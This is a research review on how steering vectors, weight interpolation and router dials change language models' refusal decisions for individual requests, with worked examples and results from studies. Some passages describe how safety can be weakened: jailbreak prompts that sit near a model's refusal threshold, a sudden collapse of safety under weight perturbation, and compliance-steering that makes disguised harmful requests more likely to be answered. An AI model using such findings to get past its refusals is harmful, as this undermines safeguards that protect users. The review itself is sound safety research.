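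Separate refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts put a tighter limit on how often two runs can disagree. At a coefficient of 10, the safety vector made Gemma refuse 60% of all 200 prompts, which allows two runs to disagree on up to 48% of them. But the model refused 95% of the harmful prompts and 25% of the benign ones, so two runs can disagree on at most 9.5% of the harmful prompts and 37.5% of the benign ones, or 23.5% overall. The separate rates also rule out the possibility that the model was equally likely to refuse every prompt, though it could still have been equally likely to refuse every prompt within each group.

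The researchers chose half of each group from prompts that the unsteered model refused and half from prompts that it answered, so they could have split the results further. Refusal rates for each of these four sets, with steering and in a new run without it, would show whether the vector made Gemma answer benign prompts that it used to refuse.

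## Steering measured request by request

The average effect of steering can rise steadily with strength while many individual requests move the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, fitted a separate steering curve to each test question. For several behaviors, steering moved the model's answers to nearly half of the questions away from the behavior the vector was meant to strengthen. Most evidence of this kind comes from multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and views. The closest study of refusal tests the same prompts at many steering strengths, but runs each prompt only once at each strength.

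### A slope for every question

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question has two possible answers, and one of them, $y^+$, fits the target behavior. The researchers measured how far the model's logit for that answer exceeded its logit for the other answer, $y^-$, when they added the steering vector with multiplier $\lambda$:

$$m(x,\lambda)=\mathrm{logit}(y^+)-\mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

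If the model must choose one of the two answers, $m$ is the log-odds that it chooses the one that fits. Tan and colleagues computed $m$ at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope steerability. They did this for dataset averages and for single questions. If Bigelow and colleagues' constant shift holds exactly, the single-question slope should be the same for every input.

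The slope varied widely between questions in every dataset, and for some questions it was negative. Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable. In datasets where steering worked well on average, the slopes formed one broad cluster. In datasets where it worked poorly, they often formed two, sometimes with one below zero.

The answer format explained part of this variation. The researchers had balanced the data so that A and B, or Yes and No, matched the behavior equally often. Even so, a vector could work better when the matching answer was B than when it was A, and the favored letter differed between datasets. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the answer that matches the behavior and 2 to the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". Questions where "Yes" matches gain 3, and questions where "No" matches lose 1. The average gain is 1, so steering appears to work, but half of the questions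 move the wrong way on every run. In many datasets, the answer format left most of the variation unexplained.

### How many samples move the wrong way

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for the cause, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. For each dataset, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions. The effect size for a question is the change in its log-odds when the vector is added at full strength:

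$$\Delta m(x)=m(x,1)-m(x,0)$$

Braun measures reliability by the share of questions for which $\Delta m$ is negative, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way. This share was about a third overall and ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even in the six datasets that responded best, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on how Braun built the vectors. The average effect in those six was 2.1 to 3.2, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 90% or more.

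A vector unrelated to the behavior would push about half of the questions in each direction, so a share near 50% doesn't mean that the vector works in reverse. The measure also ignores the size of each change, so a tiny decrease counts as much as a large one.

### What a wrong-way effect does to nesting

A negative slope for refusal breaks nesting, but the model's usual decision may not change. In a made-up example, moving the dial toward refusal lowers the log-odds of refusing each request by 1.

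| Log-odds of refusal | Refusals, laxer setting | Refusals, stricter setting | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 3 | 98% | 95% | Refuses at both |
| 0.5, then −0.5 | 62% | 38% | Refuses, then answers |
| −3, then −4 | 5% | 2% | Answers at both |

All three requests are anti-steerable, but only the second reverses. The share of requests that are anti-steerable is therefore an upper limit on the share whose usual decision reverses in the wrong direction between two settings. Braun compared logits and did not count reversals. Reversals should be more common around settings where many requests are close to even odds, which is often the middle of a dial.

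For a request with a constant negative slope, increasing the steering strength makes refusal even less likely. Only a different vector, or a strength chosen separately for each input, would help.

Braun measured negative effects in the logits, which a model computes before it picks a token at random, so these effects are not sampling noise. In tests that compare sampled responses, however, noise can look like a wrong-way effect. In Larsen's tests, for example, two runs disagreed on about 6% to 13% of harmful prompts. About half of those disagreements would go from stricter to laxer, so roughly 3% to 6% of prompts would appear to move the wrong way even if the setting had not changed.

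An effect can be stable from run to run and still depend on how the vector was built. For each behavior, Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, such as prompts with added instructions or examples. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8, but their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and for some pairs the correlation was negative. If refusal vectors behave similarly, a developer who rebuilds one could get the same average refusal rate while changing which requests the model refuses.

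### Geometry predicts behaviors better than requests

Braun found two properties of the training examples that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. The first is how closely the examples agree in direction. Each example is a pair, the same question with the answer that fits the target behavior and with the other answer, and subtracting the model's internal state for one from its state for the other gives a direction. The steering vector is the average of these directions. When the individual directions have high cosine similarity to the average, the vector tends to have larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

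The second is separability, which measures how far apart the two sets of examples lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each set's positions along the vector. When the sets overlap heavily, $d'$ is small and steering is less reliable.

Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple a change for some behaviors. The steering vector is an average of the differences between paired examples, so if those differences point in different directions, they largely cancel. For the most steerable behaviors, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times for the least steerable. The spread in the lengths of the differences was similar across behaviors, so a poorly chosen strength is unlikely to be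 the main problem. These are correlations, and Braun notes that a third factor could cause both the similar directions and the reliable steering.

The pattern holds in newer models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 multiple-choice datasets, seven of them about safety. The correlation between average steerability and a signal-to-noise ratio similar to $d'$ ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. The ratio can help a developer decide which behaviors to steer, but it doesn't identify the requests on which steering will go wrong.

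A request's threshold may be much harder to predict. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the lowest strength at which a concept appeared in the response to each prompt, which is close to a request threshold. They also measured the direction in which the model's internal state for each prompt would have to move to express the concept. Prompts with similar directions did not have similar thresholds (correlation −0.03).

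Gao and colleagues explain this by dropping the assumption that concepts have perpendicular directions. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Part of any steering vector points in the direction that produces the concept for a given prompt, and the rest points sideways. The sideways part can help the concept appear or hold it back, depending on the mix of other concepts in that prompt. Different mixes can add up to the same overall direction, so knowing that direction isn't enough to predict the sideways part's effect.

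The near-zero correlation fits this theory, but noisy measurements of the thresholds would also produce one. The test covered concepts from text, code and mathematics on two older models, but not refusal. Recording the strength at which a concept first appears doesn't show whether it stays at higher strengths.

### The same refusal prompts at many strengths

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring each request's threshold for refusal. The researchers steered two 8-billion-parameter models, Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 100 prompts from each of five test sets. They added refusal vectors on harmless prompts at every whole-number strength up to 8, and subtracted them on harmful prompts at every whole-number strength up to 12. A judging model labeled each response as a refusal, compliance, off-topic or gibberish. For each prompt, the researchers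 found the lowest strength at which the decision changed as intended and the text was still intact.

The thresholds were in a sensible order on average. The table gives the median for harmless prompts under the vector that performed best overall.

| Harmless test set | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench (sounds harmful) | 1 | 2.5 |
| XSTest (sounds harmful) | 3 | 5 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 4 | 6 |

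As steering toward refusal grew stronger, both models tended to refuse risky-sounding prompts before ordinary ones, as a coherent policy would. But this pattern compares medians for whole test sets, and a model that refuses a prompt at one strength may still answer it at a higher one.

The study's main score has the same limitation, because it counts a prompt as changed if any strength changes the model's decision. With the same vector, Tülu complied at one or more strengths with 99% of the harmful prompts it had not complied with before steering. But among the even-numbered strengths, for which Bodin and colleagues list compliance rates, the highest rate was 88% on one harmful test set and 93% on the other. Tülu may have started complying with some prompts only at higher strengths, and may have complied with others and then stopped as the strength increased, but the totals can't distinguish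 these cases.

Trying many strengths also makes a chance refusal more likely. Steering in a random direction made Tülu refuse 25% of the harmless prompts at some strength, compared with only 6% for Llama. On harmless prompts, the judge's labels matched a search for standard refusal phrases on 85% of responses, so a single apparent reversal could be a labeling mistake.

Bodin and colleagues collected a response to each prompt at each strength, which suits counting reversals. But the models always picked the most likely token, so the data contain no repeated runs and can't show how close a decision was. A search found no study that follows the same requests through several refusal settings with repeated runs at each, though one may exist.

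*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) does include repeated runs, but for a different behavior. It changed a single neuron to make a model's replies colder. Average coldness generally rose with steering strength but dipped at some intermediate settings. The final comparison ran each of nine prompts three times and averaged all 27 replies, so it can't show whether replies to individual prompts became less cold as strength increased.

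### A decision or a choice of words

The anti-steerable questions in multiple-choice tests may be weak evidence about refusal in conversation. Tan and Braun built their standard vectors from the model's internal state at the answer letter or word. Bodin and colleagues built a refusal vector from answer letters and tested it on open-ended requests, where it did no better than a random direction. They used a score from 0 to 1 that averages the shares of harmful and harmless prompts changed as intended. The answer-letter vector scored 0.17 on Tülu and 0.03 on Llama, while the random direction scored 0.18 and 0.08. The study's seven main vectors, each built from the last token of the requests in one safety dataset, scored 0.67 to 0.99 across the two models. A vector can therefore distinguish between answer letters without controlling the decision they stand for.

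*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calculates which output tokens a steering direction promotes. Steering raised the probability of a target word when the direction gave that word a high weight, and had unpredictable effects when the direction promoted unrelated words. Cheng and colleagues found that part of a refusal vector's effect passes through the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and that this part favors the same words in the same order whatever the request. This partly supports a constant shift, though the vector's other effects can still depend on the request.

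In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering recreates the internal state that a model would normally use. They first showed that editing a model's internal state can change its later reasoning. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then altered its internal record of the current state. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another.

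Ordinary steering, by contrast, can produce the right answer without recreating the internal state that normally leads to it. Shih and colleagues steered one model to change verbs to the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's internal states with and without a clear demonstration of the task. When shortened to that natural length, the vectors had little effect. Inserting the natural state at one layer produced less than 2% of the effect of inserting it at all the remaining layers.

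Refusal may be different, and Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering had a strong effect. But if their finding extends to refusal, a steered model could refuse a request without representing it as harmful in the usual way. We would then have less reason to expect its refusals to follow the risk of each request, though the median thresholds from Bodin and colleagues suggest that they still roughly do.

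*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that reliably identify examples of a concept but make the concept less common when added. The effect grew fairly steadily with steering strength and appeared in averages over prompts, so it wasn't caused by a few unusual inputs. A developer therefore has to steer with a vector to check its sign, because classifying examples correctly doesn't show which way the vector will push the behavior.

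### Changes that ordinary tests miss

A steering vector can also change how a model responds to requests that the usual test sets omit. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They either included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples or used a method designed to protect correct refusals. They then tested general ability, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of similar requests disguised with adversarial text.

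The first two checks mostly looked fine. The simplest method, a difference of averages, had these effects on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests, first test set | 84% | 92% |
| Compliance with harmless requests, second test set | 43% | 58% |
| Safety score, plainly harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Safety score, disguised harmful requests | 55% | 27% |

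The score on disguised requests fell for every method and model, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Goyal and Daumé found that a model's internal states for disguised requests are close to those for harmless ones, at least in the Qwen model they examined. A vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests would then also encourage compliance with disguised ones.

Steering may have affected Llama's responses to plain and disguised requests about equally, with the plain requests so far from their thresholds that few decisions changed. The fall from 55% to 27% on disguised requests is a shift of about −1.2 in log-odds. The same shift would lower the 97% on plain requests to 91%, not far from the measured 93%. This explanation doesn't fit Gemma-2-2B, whose safety score rose from 92% to 96% on plain requests and fell by 10 to 16 points on disguised ones, unless the small rise was due to chance.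 Goyal and Daumé report averages for each test set, so their results can't show whether steering toward compliance also made the model refuse any requests it had previously answered.

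## Sweeps along the line between two models' weights

Averaging the weights of two related models usually produces a working model, but that model can still make inconsistent decisions. The most detailed sweeps along the line between two models concern how much a model reasons before it answers, not safety. In these sweeps, accuracy often changes gradually, while the share of responses with explicit reasoning can go from almost none to all when the setting moves by 0.2. None of the studies reports how decisions on individual requests change along the line.

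### Why averaging weights can work

A network's output depends on its weights in a nonlinear way, so a model halfway between two working models could easily produce nonsense. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) tested this with GPT-2 Large in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned one copy on positive movie reviews and another on negative ones. The interpolated models wrote about as fluently as the endpoints, and their text became steadily more positive as the weights moved toward the positive model. But when the researchers interpolated between two smaller models that had the same architecture but were pre-trained separately, every model in between failed at basic language tasks.

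The shared starting point makes the difference. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way from those of the pre-trained model, $\theta_0$, and over a short distance a smooth nonlinear function is close to a straight line. If $z_x(\theta)$ stands for the logits that a model with weights $\theta$ produces for request $x$, then

$$z_x(\theta)\approx z_x(\theta_0)+\nabla z_x(\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

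When this holds at both endpoints, averaging their weights has the same effect as averaging their logits:

$$z_x\left(\lambda\theta_{\text{strict}}+(1-\lambda)\theta_{\text{permissive}}\right)\approx\lambda z_x(\theta_{\text{strict}})+(1-\lambda)z_x(\theta_{\text{permissive}})$$

Rofin and colleagues found almost identical average curves for sentiment and fluency whether they blended their models' weights or logits. But blending weights can also be a poor approximation of blending logits, which may be why Liu and colleagues got worse results from averaging weights than from averaging logits.

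Where the approximation is good, weight interpolation should be about as orderly as logit mixing. Where it is less good, the next term of the expansion matters. Let $\ell_x(\lambda)$ be the log-odds of refusing request $x$ at setting $\lambda$, and let $c_x$ be the curvature of those log-odds along the line. Then

$$\ell_x(\lambda)\approx\lambda\,\ell_x(1)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell_x(0)-\frac{c_x}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

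The curvature $c_x$ can differ for every request. The log-odds change direction along the line if $|c_x|/2$ is larger than the gap between the endpoints' log-odds, so reversals need the least curvature on requests where the endpoints have similar log-odds. For example, suppose both models refuse a request with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time, and $c_x$ is 16. The model halfway between them has log-odds of −1 and refuses only 27% of the time.

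### What low loss leaves open

Researchers call two models linearly connected if performance doesn't collapse anywhere on the line between them. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, give the usual definition of linear mode connectivity. For every setting between 0 and 1, the loss $L$ (a measure of error) must not exceed that of the worse endpoint by more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

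$$L\left(\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2\right)\le\max\{L(\theta_1),L(\theta_2)\}+\epsilon$$

We can learn very little about a strictness dial from this condition, because a decision that is correct for one endpoint can be wrong for the other. Suppose the strict model refuses all of ten borderline requests, the permissive model answers all ten, and the loss counts answers as errors. The permissive model is then the worse endpoint and has the highest possible loss, so any model between the two would pass the test, whichever requests it refused.

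Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, use a more demanding version. They consider several rewards and require the blended model to earn at least the weighted average of the endpoints' scores on every reward $R_k$:

$$R_k\left(\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2\right)\ge\lambda R_k(\theta_1)+(1-\lambda)R_k(\theta_2)$$

Disordered behavior can meet even this condition. The three patterns in the earlier table of five requests have the same average refusal rate, which rises in a straight line. If one reward is the share of requests refused and another is the share answered, all three patterns satisfy the condition exactly. Both definitions, and the evidence that usually supports them, concern averages over a test set.

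### Early evidence of smooth control

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning, each on a different reward. For news summaries, one reward favored completeness and the other favored factual accuracy. Models interpolated between the two copies' weights earned higher average rewards than a straight line between the endpoints' rewards would predict. Their tradeoffs were also close to those of models trained directly on blends of the two rewards, which required a new training run for each blend. The researchers proved that this should approximately hold in a simplified setting where the weights stay close together and the rewards are quadratic functions of them. Their language tasks included summaries, movie reviews and helpful assistance, but did not measure refusal.

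In Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's sweeps, average scores for politeness, formality and simplicity rose in nearly straight lines, while those for sentiment and humor leveled off near one or both endpoints. When the researchers extended the line past the endpoints, the scores kept changing predictably down to a setting of about −1 and up to about 2. Beyond that range, they became erratic as the text broke down.

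### Safety along weight paths

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated from Llama-2-7B, a base model without safety training, to its chat version. At each of 20 steps, they ran 80 harmful prompts and searched the responses for standard refusal phrases. The chat model complied far less often than the base model, and the compliance rate stayed flat near the chat model.

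Part of this curve was a measurement artifact. When given the chat model's prompt format, the base model sometimes repeated the format's safety instructions, and the phrase search counted this as a refusal. A base model is also an odd permissive endpoint, because it has not learned to follow instructions reliably.

In the study's better-known experiment, Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. They found what they call a safety basin: small changes left the models about as safe as before, but beyond a certain distance safety collapsed almost all at once, while the text stayed fluent. Because a random direction doesn't lead to a second model, this experiment measures how much disturbance a model's safety can withstand, not how the models between a strict and a permissive version behave.

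This steep fall could still be orderly, as could any sudden change in an average. But the basin experiments used only harmful prompts, so they can't show whether the disturbed models also began to refuse harmless ones.

The results were different for jailbreak prompts, which attackers design to get past a model's refusals. Of six that had worked against Llama-2 in an earlier benchmark, four worked on the undisturbed model. Some versions with slightly disturbed weights resisted them much better. Attackers often tune such prompts to one model's exact weights, which probably leaves them close to the point where the model switches between refusing and complying. A very small move along a weight dial could therefore change the model's response to a jailbreak prompt without visibly affecting ordinary requests.

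The size of the basin also depends on later training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on different sets of 3,000 harmless examples. They scored safety over 100 random directions as the average of 100% minus the success rate of harmful requests. The score fell from 78.5 to 65.5 when they chose examples that called for moderate changes to the weights, and to 48.8 when they chose examples that called for the largest changes. A developer who fine-tunes one endpoint may therefore need to recalibrate the whole dial, even if the new training data is unrelated to safety.

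More recent evidence shows that moving weights toward a safer model doesn't always increase refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) replaced blocks of an unaligned model's weights with the matching blocks from its aligned version. In two pairs of models, adding aligned blocks sometimes reduced the refusal rate on malicious prompts. When that happened, the model must have become less likely to refuse at least some of the prompts, even though more of its weights matched the aligned model's. Swapping blocks doesn't follow the straight line between the two models, so this isn't direct evidence of reversals under interpolation, but it does show that blending weights can break nesting when the endpoints are in the expected order.

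### Abrupt changes in reasoning style

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, studied two pairs of Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Each pair consists of an "Instruct" model, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" model, which writes out long reasoning first. The researchers measured how far apart the two models are relative to the size of the Instruct model's weights:

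$$d=\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{thinking}}-\theta_{\text{instruct}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_{\text{instruct}}\rVert}$$

The two models' weights were 7.9% apart in the smaller pair and 3.8% apart in the larger one, compared with about 0.6% in two pairs from earlier successful mergers. Lan and colleagues therefore suspected that the interpolated models might fail. A separate test seemed to support this. When the researchers discarded a random half of the weight differences and scaled up the rest, the models almost completely lost their command of language.

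However, neither pair collapsed along the straight line. Accuracy on three mathematics competitions and response length both generally rose with the weight on the Thinking model, though some blends were more accurate than the Thinking model and used fewer tokens. Creative writing scores fell at some settings, mainly because responses mixed the two models' formats, for instance by including stray reasoning tags. This is a mild case of a blend producing pieces of both endpoints in one response.

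Accuracy and length changed slowly at low settings, then rose quickly between about 0.6 and 0.7. The researchers swept this range again in steps of 0.01 and repeated each experiment 20 times. With the 30-billion-parameter pair, most of the gain on the AIME 2024 problems came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three, accuracy did not rise much until about 0.69.

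We would expect this order if each problem had its own threshold, higher for harder problems. But Lan and colleagues report only averages for each competition, so we can't tell whether a problem solved at 0.62 was still solved at 0.65. They suggest that interpolation approximates the checkpoints a model would pass through if further training turned the Instruct model into the Thinking model. They concede that this idea has no rigorous mathematical basis and that Qwen's developers did not train the models that way.

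*Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same two pairs and describes three stages as the setting rises from 0, the Instruct model, to 1, the Thinking model. For the 4-billion-parameter pair, responses below 0.4 contain almost no explicit reasoning, although they can become longer. Between 0.4 and 0.6, explicit reasoning appears in nearly all responses. Above 0.6, responses keep getting longer and accuracy levels off. The table shows the results on AIME 2025 and on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as length limits.

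| Setting | AIME, explicit reasoning | AIME, accuracy | AIME, tokens | IFEval, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% |

Measures change in different ways as the blend moves from the Instruct model to the Thinking model. Explicit reasoning jumps, while AIME accuracy climbs fairly steadily. IFEval accuracy falls almost 15 points below the lower-scoring endpoint before it recovers. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to longer responses that break the length limits in some prompts. At a setting of 0.4, the average IFEval response had 6,492 tokens, compared with 1,174 for the Instruct model and 2,091 for the Thinking model.

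The columns also help explain why the two studies place the abrupt change at different settings for the same 4-billion-parameter pair. Wu and colleagues define their middle stage mainly by explicit reasoning, which already reaches 100% at 0.6. Lan and colleagues track accuracy and length, which both still rise considerably between 0.6 and 0.8 in the table.

### The claim of smooth, monotone change

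Yang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair and a second pair with 7 billion parameters, and they argue that interpolation changes reasoning gradually and predictably, without discrete jumps. Accuracy and response length rose smoothly as the setting went from 0 to 0.9. They also recorded the model's internal state at the token that starts its reasoning, on 50 mathematics problems. The state's position along the direction in which it varied most had a correlation of 0.974 with the setting.

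Their results table nevertheless shows the same jump. The figures below are for the 4-billion-parameter pair. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the last two columns are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Setting | GSM8K, explicit reasoning | GSM8K, accuracy | Five tests, explicit reasoning | Five tests, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 94.3% | 0% | 78.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 94.0% | 0% | 81.0% |
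| 0.5 | 83% | 95.1% | 64% | 85.3% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 95.4% | 100% | 89.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 88.2% |

The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement. Accuracy is a poor measure of changes in behavior. On GSM8K, the model's way of answering changed completely between 0.3 and 0.7, but accuracy moved by less than two points because both endpoints solve nearly all the problems. Combining tests smooths the curve further. If the model switches to explicit reasoning at different settings for easy and hard problems, the average rises gradually even if the switch on each problem is abrupt.

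The apparent shape of the change also depends on the spacing of the grid. Settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give 0%, 64% and 100%, which could reflect a steady rise. Wu and colleagues used closer spacing and found that almost all of the change on AIME 2025 occurs between 0.4 and 0.6. They call the middle stage a "dramatic phase transition" but also describe the control over explicit reasoning as "smooth and precise". Lan and colleagues used steps of 0.01 and found that the main rise on AIME 2024 spans about three steps, so a curve that looks like a jump on a coarse grid can have intermediate averages on a finer one.

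"Continuous" also has a weaker meaning in mathematics than in ordinary speech. Yang and colleagues prove that a model's internal state $h$ for a given input changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in setting:

$$\lVert h_\lambda-h_{\lambda'}\rVert\le C\,|\lambda-\lambda'|$$

They do not calculate $C$, which accumulates across the layers and could be very large. A continuous curve can also be steep. The probability $1/(1+e^{-100(\lambda-0.5)})$ is continuous and always rising, yet it goes from under 1% at $\lambda = 0.45$ to over 99% at $\lambda = 0.55$. The internal state can move evenly along its path while the behavior changes abruptly at one point.

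The argument for monotone accuracy relies on assumptions that already exclude abrupt changes. One is that the Thinking model is at least as likely as the Instruct model to solve each problem. The other limits how quickly accuracy can depart from a straight line between the endpoints, which keeps the slope of the average curve between zero and twice the slope of that line. Average accuracy would then never fall, but in the table it falls from 89.9% at a setting of 0.7 to 88.2% at 1, and the IFEval results are a much larger exception on another kind of task. The proof also covers only average accuracy, so the model could get worse at some problems as the setting rises.

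The two groups describe the same weight difference in opposite terms. Yang and colleagues call the models similar because the cosine similarity of their weights is above 0.99 in every layer, while Lan and colleagues call the distance of 7.9% large. The measurements agree, since a relative distance of 7.9% between weight vectors of equal length corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.997.

Refusal probably behaves more like explicit reasoning than like accuracy, because the first few tokens of a response largely determine whether the model refuses and whether it reasons explicitly. Most decisions to refuse or comply might therefore change within a narrow part of the line between the two models' weights. No study here has tested this with a strict and a permissive version of the same chat model.

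### What the sweeps recorded for individual requests

At a setting of 0.5, about 60% of responses to AIME 2025 problems contained explicit reasoning. The model could have reasoned explicitly on the same 60% of problems every time, or chosen at random on each problem whether to do so. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem, which is more than enough to tell these cases apart, but they report only the overall percentage.

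They ran each IFEval prompt eight times and report both the average accuracy and the share of prompts with at least one correct response. At 0.5, these were 68.8% and 93.0%. Only prompts with both correct and incorrect responses contribute to this 24-point gap, and each adds at most seven-eighths of its share, so at least 28% of prompts must have had mixed results. The gap was only 6 points for the Instruct model and 8 for the Thinking model, which suggests that the middle setting was less consistent between runs than either endpoint.

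The pattern was different on AIME 2025, where the corresponding gap over 64 runs was 30 points for the Instruct model, 34 at a setting of 0.4, 28 at 0.5 and 10 for the Thinking model. Consistency changed little at first, then increased. Both comparisons measure whether responses were correct, and a model can use the same style every time but be right only sometimes.

Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring a threshold for each request. They ran each training problem repeatedly at several settings to train a small model that picks a setting for each problem. One version used the lowest setting that gave the highest accuracy on each problem. They found these values noisy because of random sampling and got better results by comparing pairs of settings. They did not publish the curves for individual problems, so it isn't known how often a problem solved at one setting was missed at a higher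 one.

Their averages for separate tests do suggest a consistent order. With the 7-billion-parameter pair set to 0.5, explicit reasoning appeared in 71% of responses on GSM8K, 13% on the harder MATH-500 and none on AIME. At 0.7, it appeared in 99%, 95% and 50% to 60%. The order was the same at both settings, as it would be under a coherent policy, but the model reasoned explicitly most often on the easiest problems, which required it least.

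The earlier studies recorded less. Rofin and colleagues plotted next-word probabilities along the line for one prompt, "The movie was", and found that positive words became steadily more likely and negative words steadily less likely. This is a request-level curve, but only for sentiment on a single prompt. Peng and colleagues studied safety and ran the same 80 prompts at every step, so they could have used their data to see which refusals disappeared and whether any came back, but they published only the average rates. They also made the model's output deterministic, so they could not have measured disagreement between runs.

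## Router settings and input-dependent gates

A router can apply a different blend to each request or token, so a middle setting doesn't have to treat a question about firewalls the same way as a request for help with a cyberattack. This should make its decisions more orderly than those of a uniform blend, if the router can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Published averages are broadly consistent with this. However, the formulas behind the UpSafe°C dial allow the model to treat some requests less strictly as the setting gets stricter, and no study here measured how often decisions on individual requests flip.

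### How UpSafe°C learns to route

Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier on the model's internal state at each layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then add their safety experts to the three layers where the classifier has the lowest error. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are layers 13, 17 and 18. Each safety expert starts as a copy of the layer's general expert.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers switch off the general expert and train the safety experts and the router on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In the second, they freeze all the experts and train only the router, on the same requests plus 915 harmless ones. This stage rewards the router for favoring the safety experts on harmful requests and the general expert on harmless ones. The router therefore acts as a harmfulness classifier, and the dial changes how readily it favors the safety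 experts.

For each token, the model uses the two experts with the highest scores and averages their outputs, weighted by those scores. There is only one general expert, so at least one of the two is a safety expert, though its weight can be close to zero.

### Two requests at five settings

The dial $\tau$ adds a bias to each expert's score and then divides the result by

$$s(\tau)=1.5^{\,1-|2\tau-1|}-1+\delta$$

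where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At settings of 0.25 and 0.75 the divisor is 0.22, less than half its value in the middle. A gap of 1 between two experts' biased scores splits the weight between them 88 to 12 at a setting of 0.5, but 99 to 1 at 0.25 or 0.75.

Sun and colleagues do not give a value for $C$, the constant that sets the size of the bias, so the example below assumes $C = 1$. Suppose that, for one token of a borderline request, the router gives the general expert a score of 1.0 and the safety experts 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For a second request that looks harmless, the general expert's score is 2.0 instead. The table shows the general expert's weight after the model selects two experts.

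| Setting | Borderline request | Harmless-looking request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 91% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 36% | 98% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

For the borderline request, the general expert loses weight as the setting gets stricter, as a developer would hope. But at a setting of 0.875, a second safety expert overtakes the general expert, whose weight drops at once from about 6% to zero. Steering, logit mixing and weight interpolation have no such jumps in a standard model, because a small enough change in their settings makes only a small change in the probability of each next token.

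The harmless-looking request moves the wrong way between 0.5 and 1. The bias favors the safety experts more at stricter settings, but the shrinking divisor also strengthens whatever preference the router already has. If $d$ is the general expert's lead over the best safety expert before the bias, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{d-\tfrac{4}{3}C(\tau-0.5)}{s(\tau)}$$

When $d$ is more than about $0.55C$, turning the dial up from 0.5 initially gives the general expert more weight. When $d$ is more than about $0.67C$, the general expert gets the most weight even at the strictest setting.

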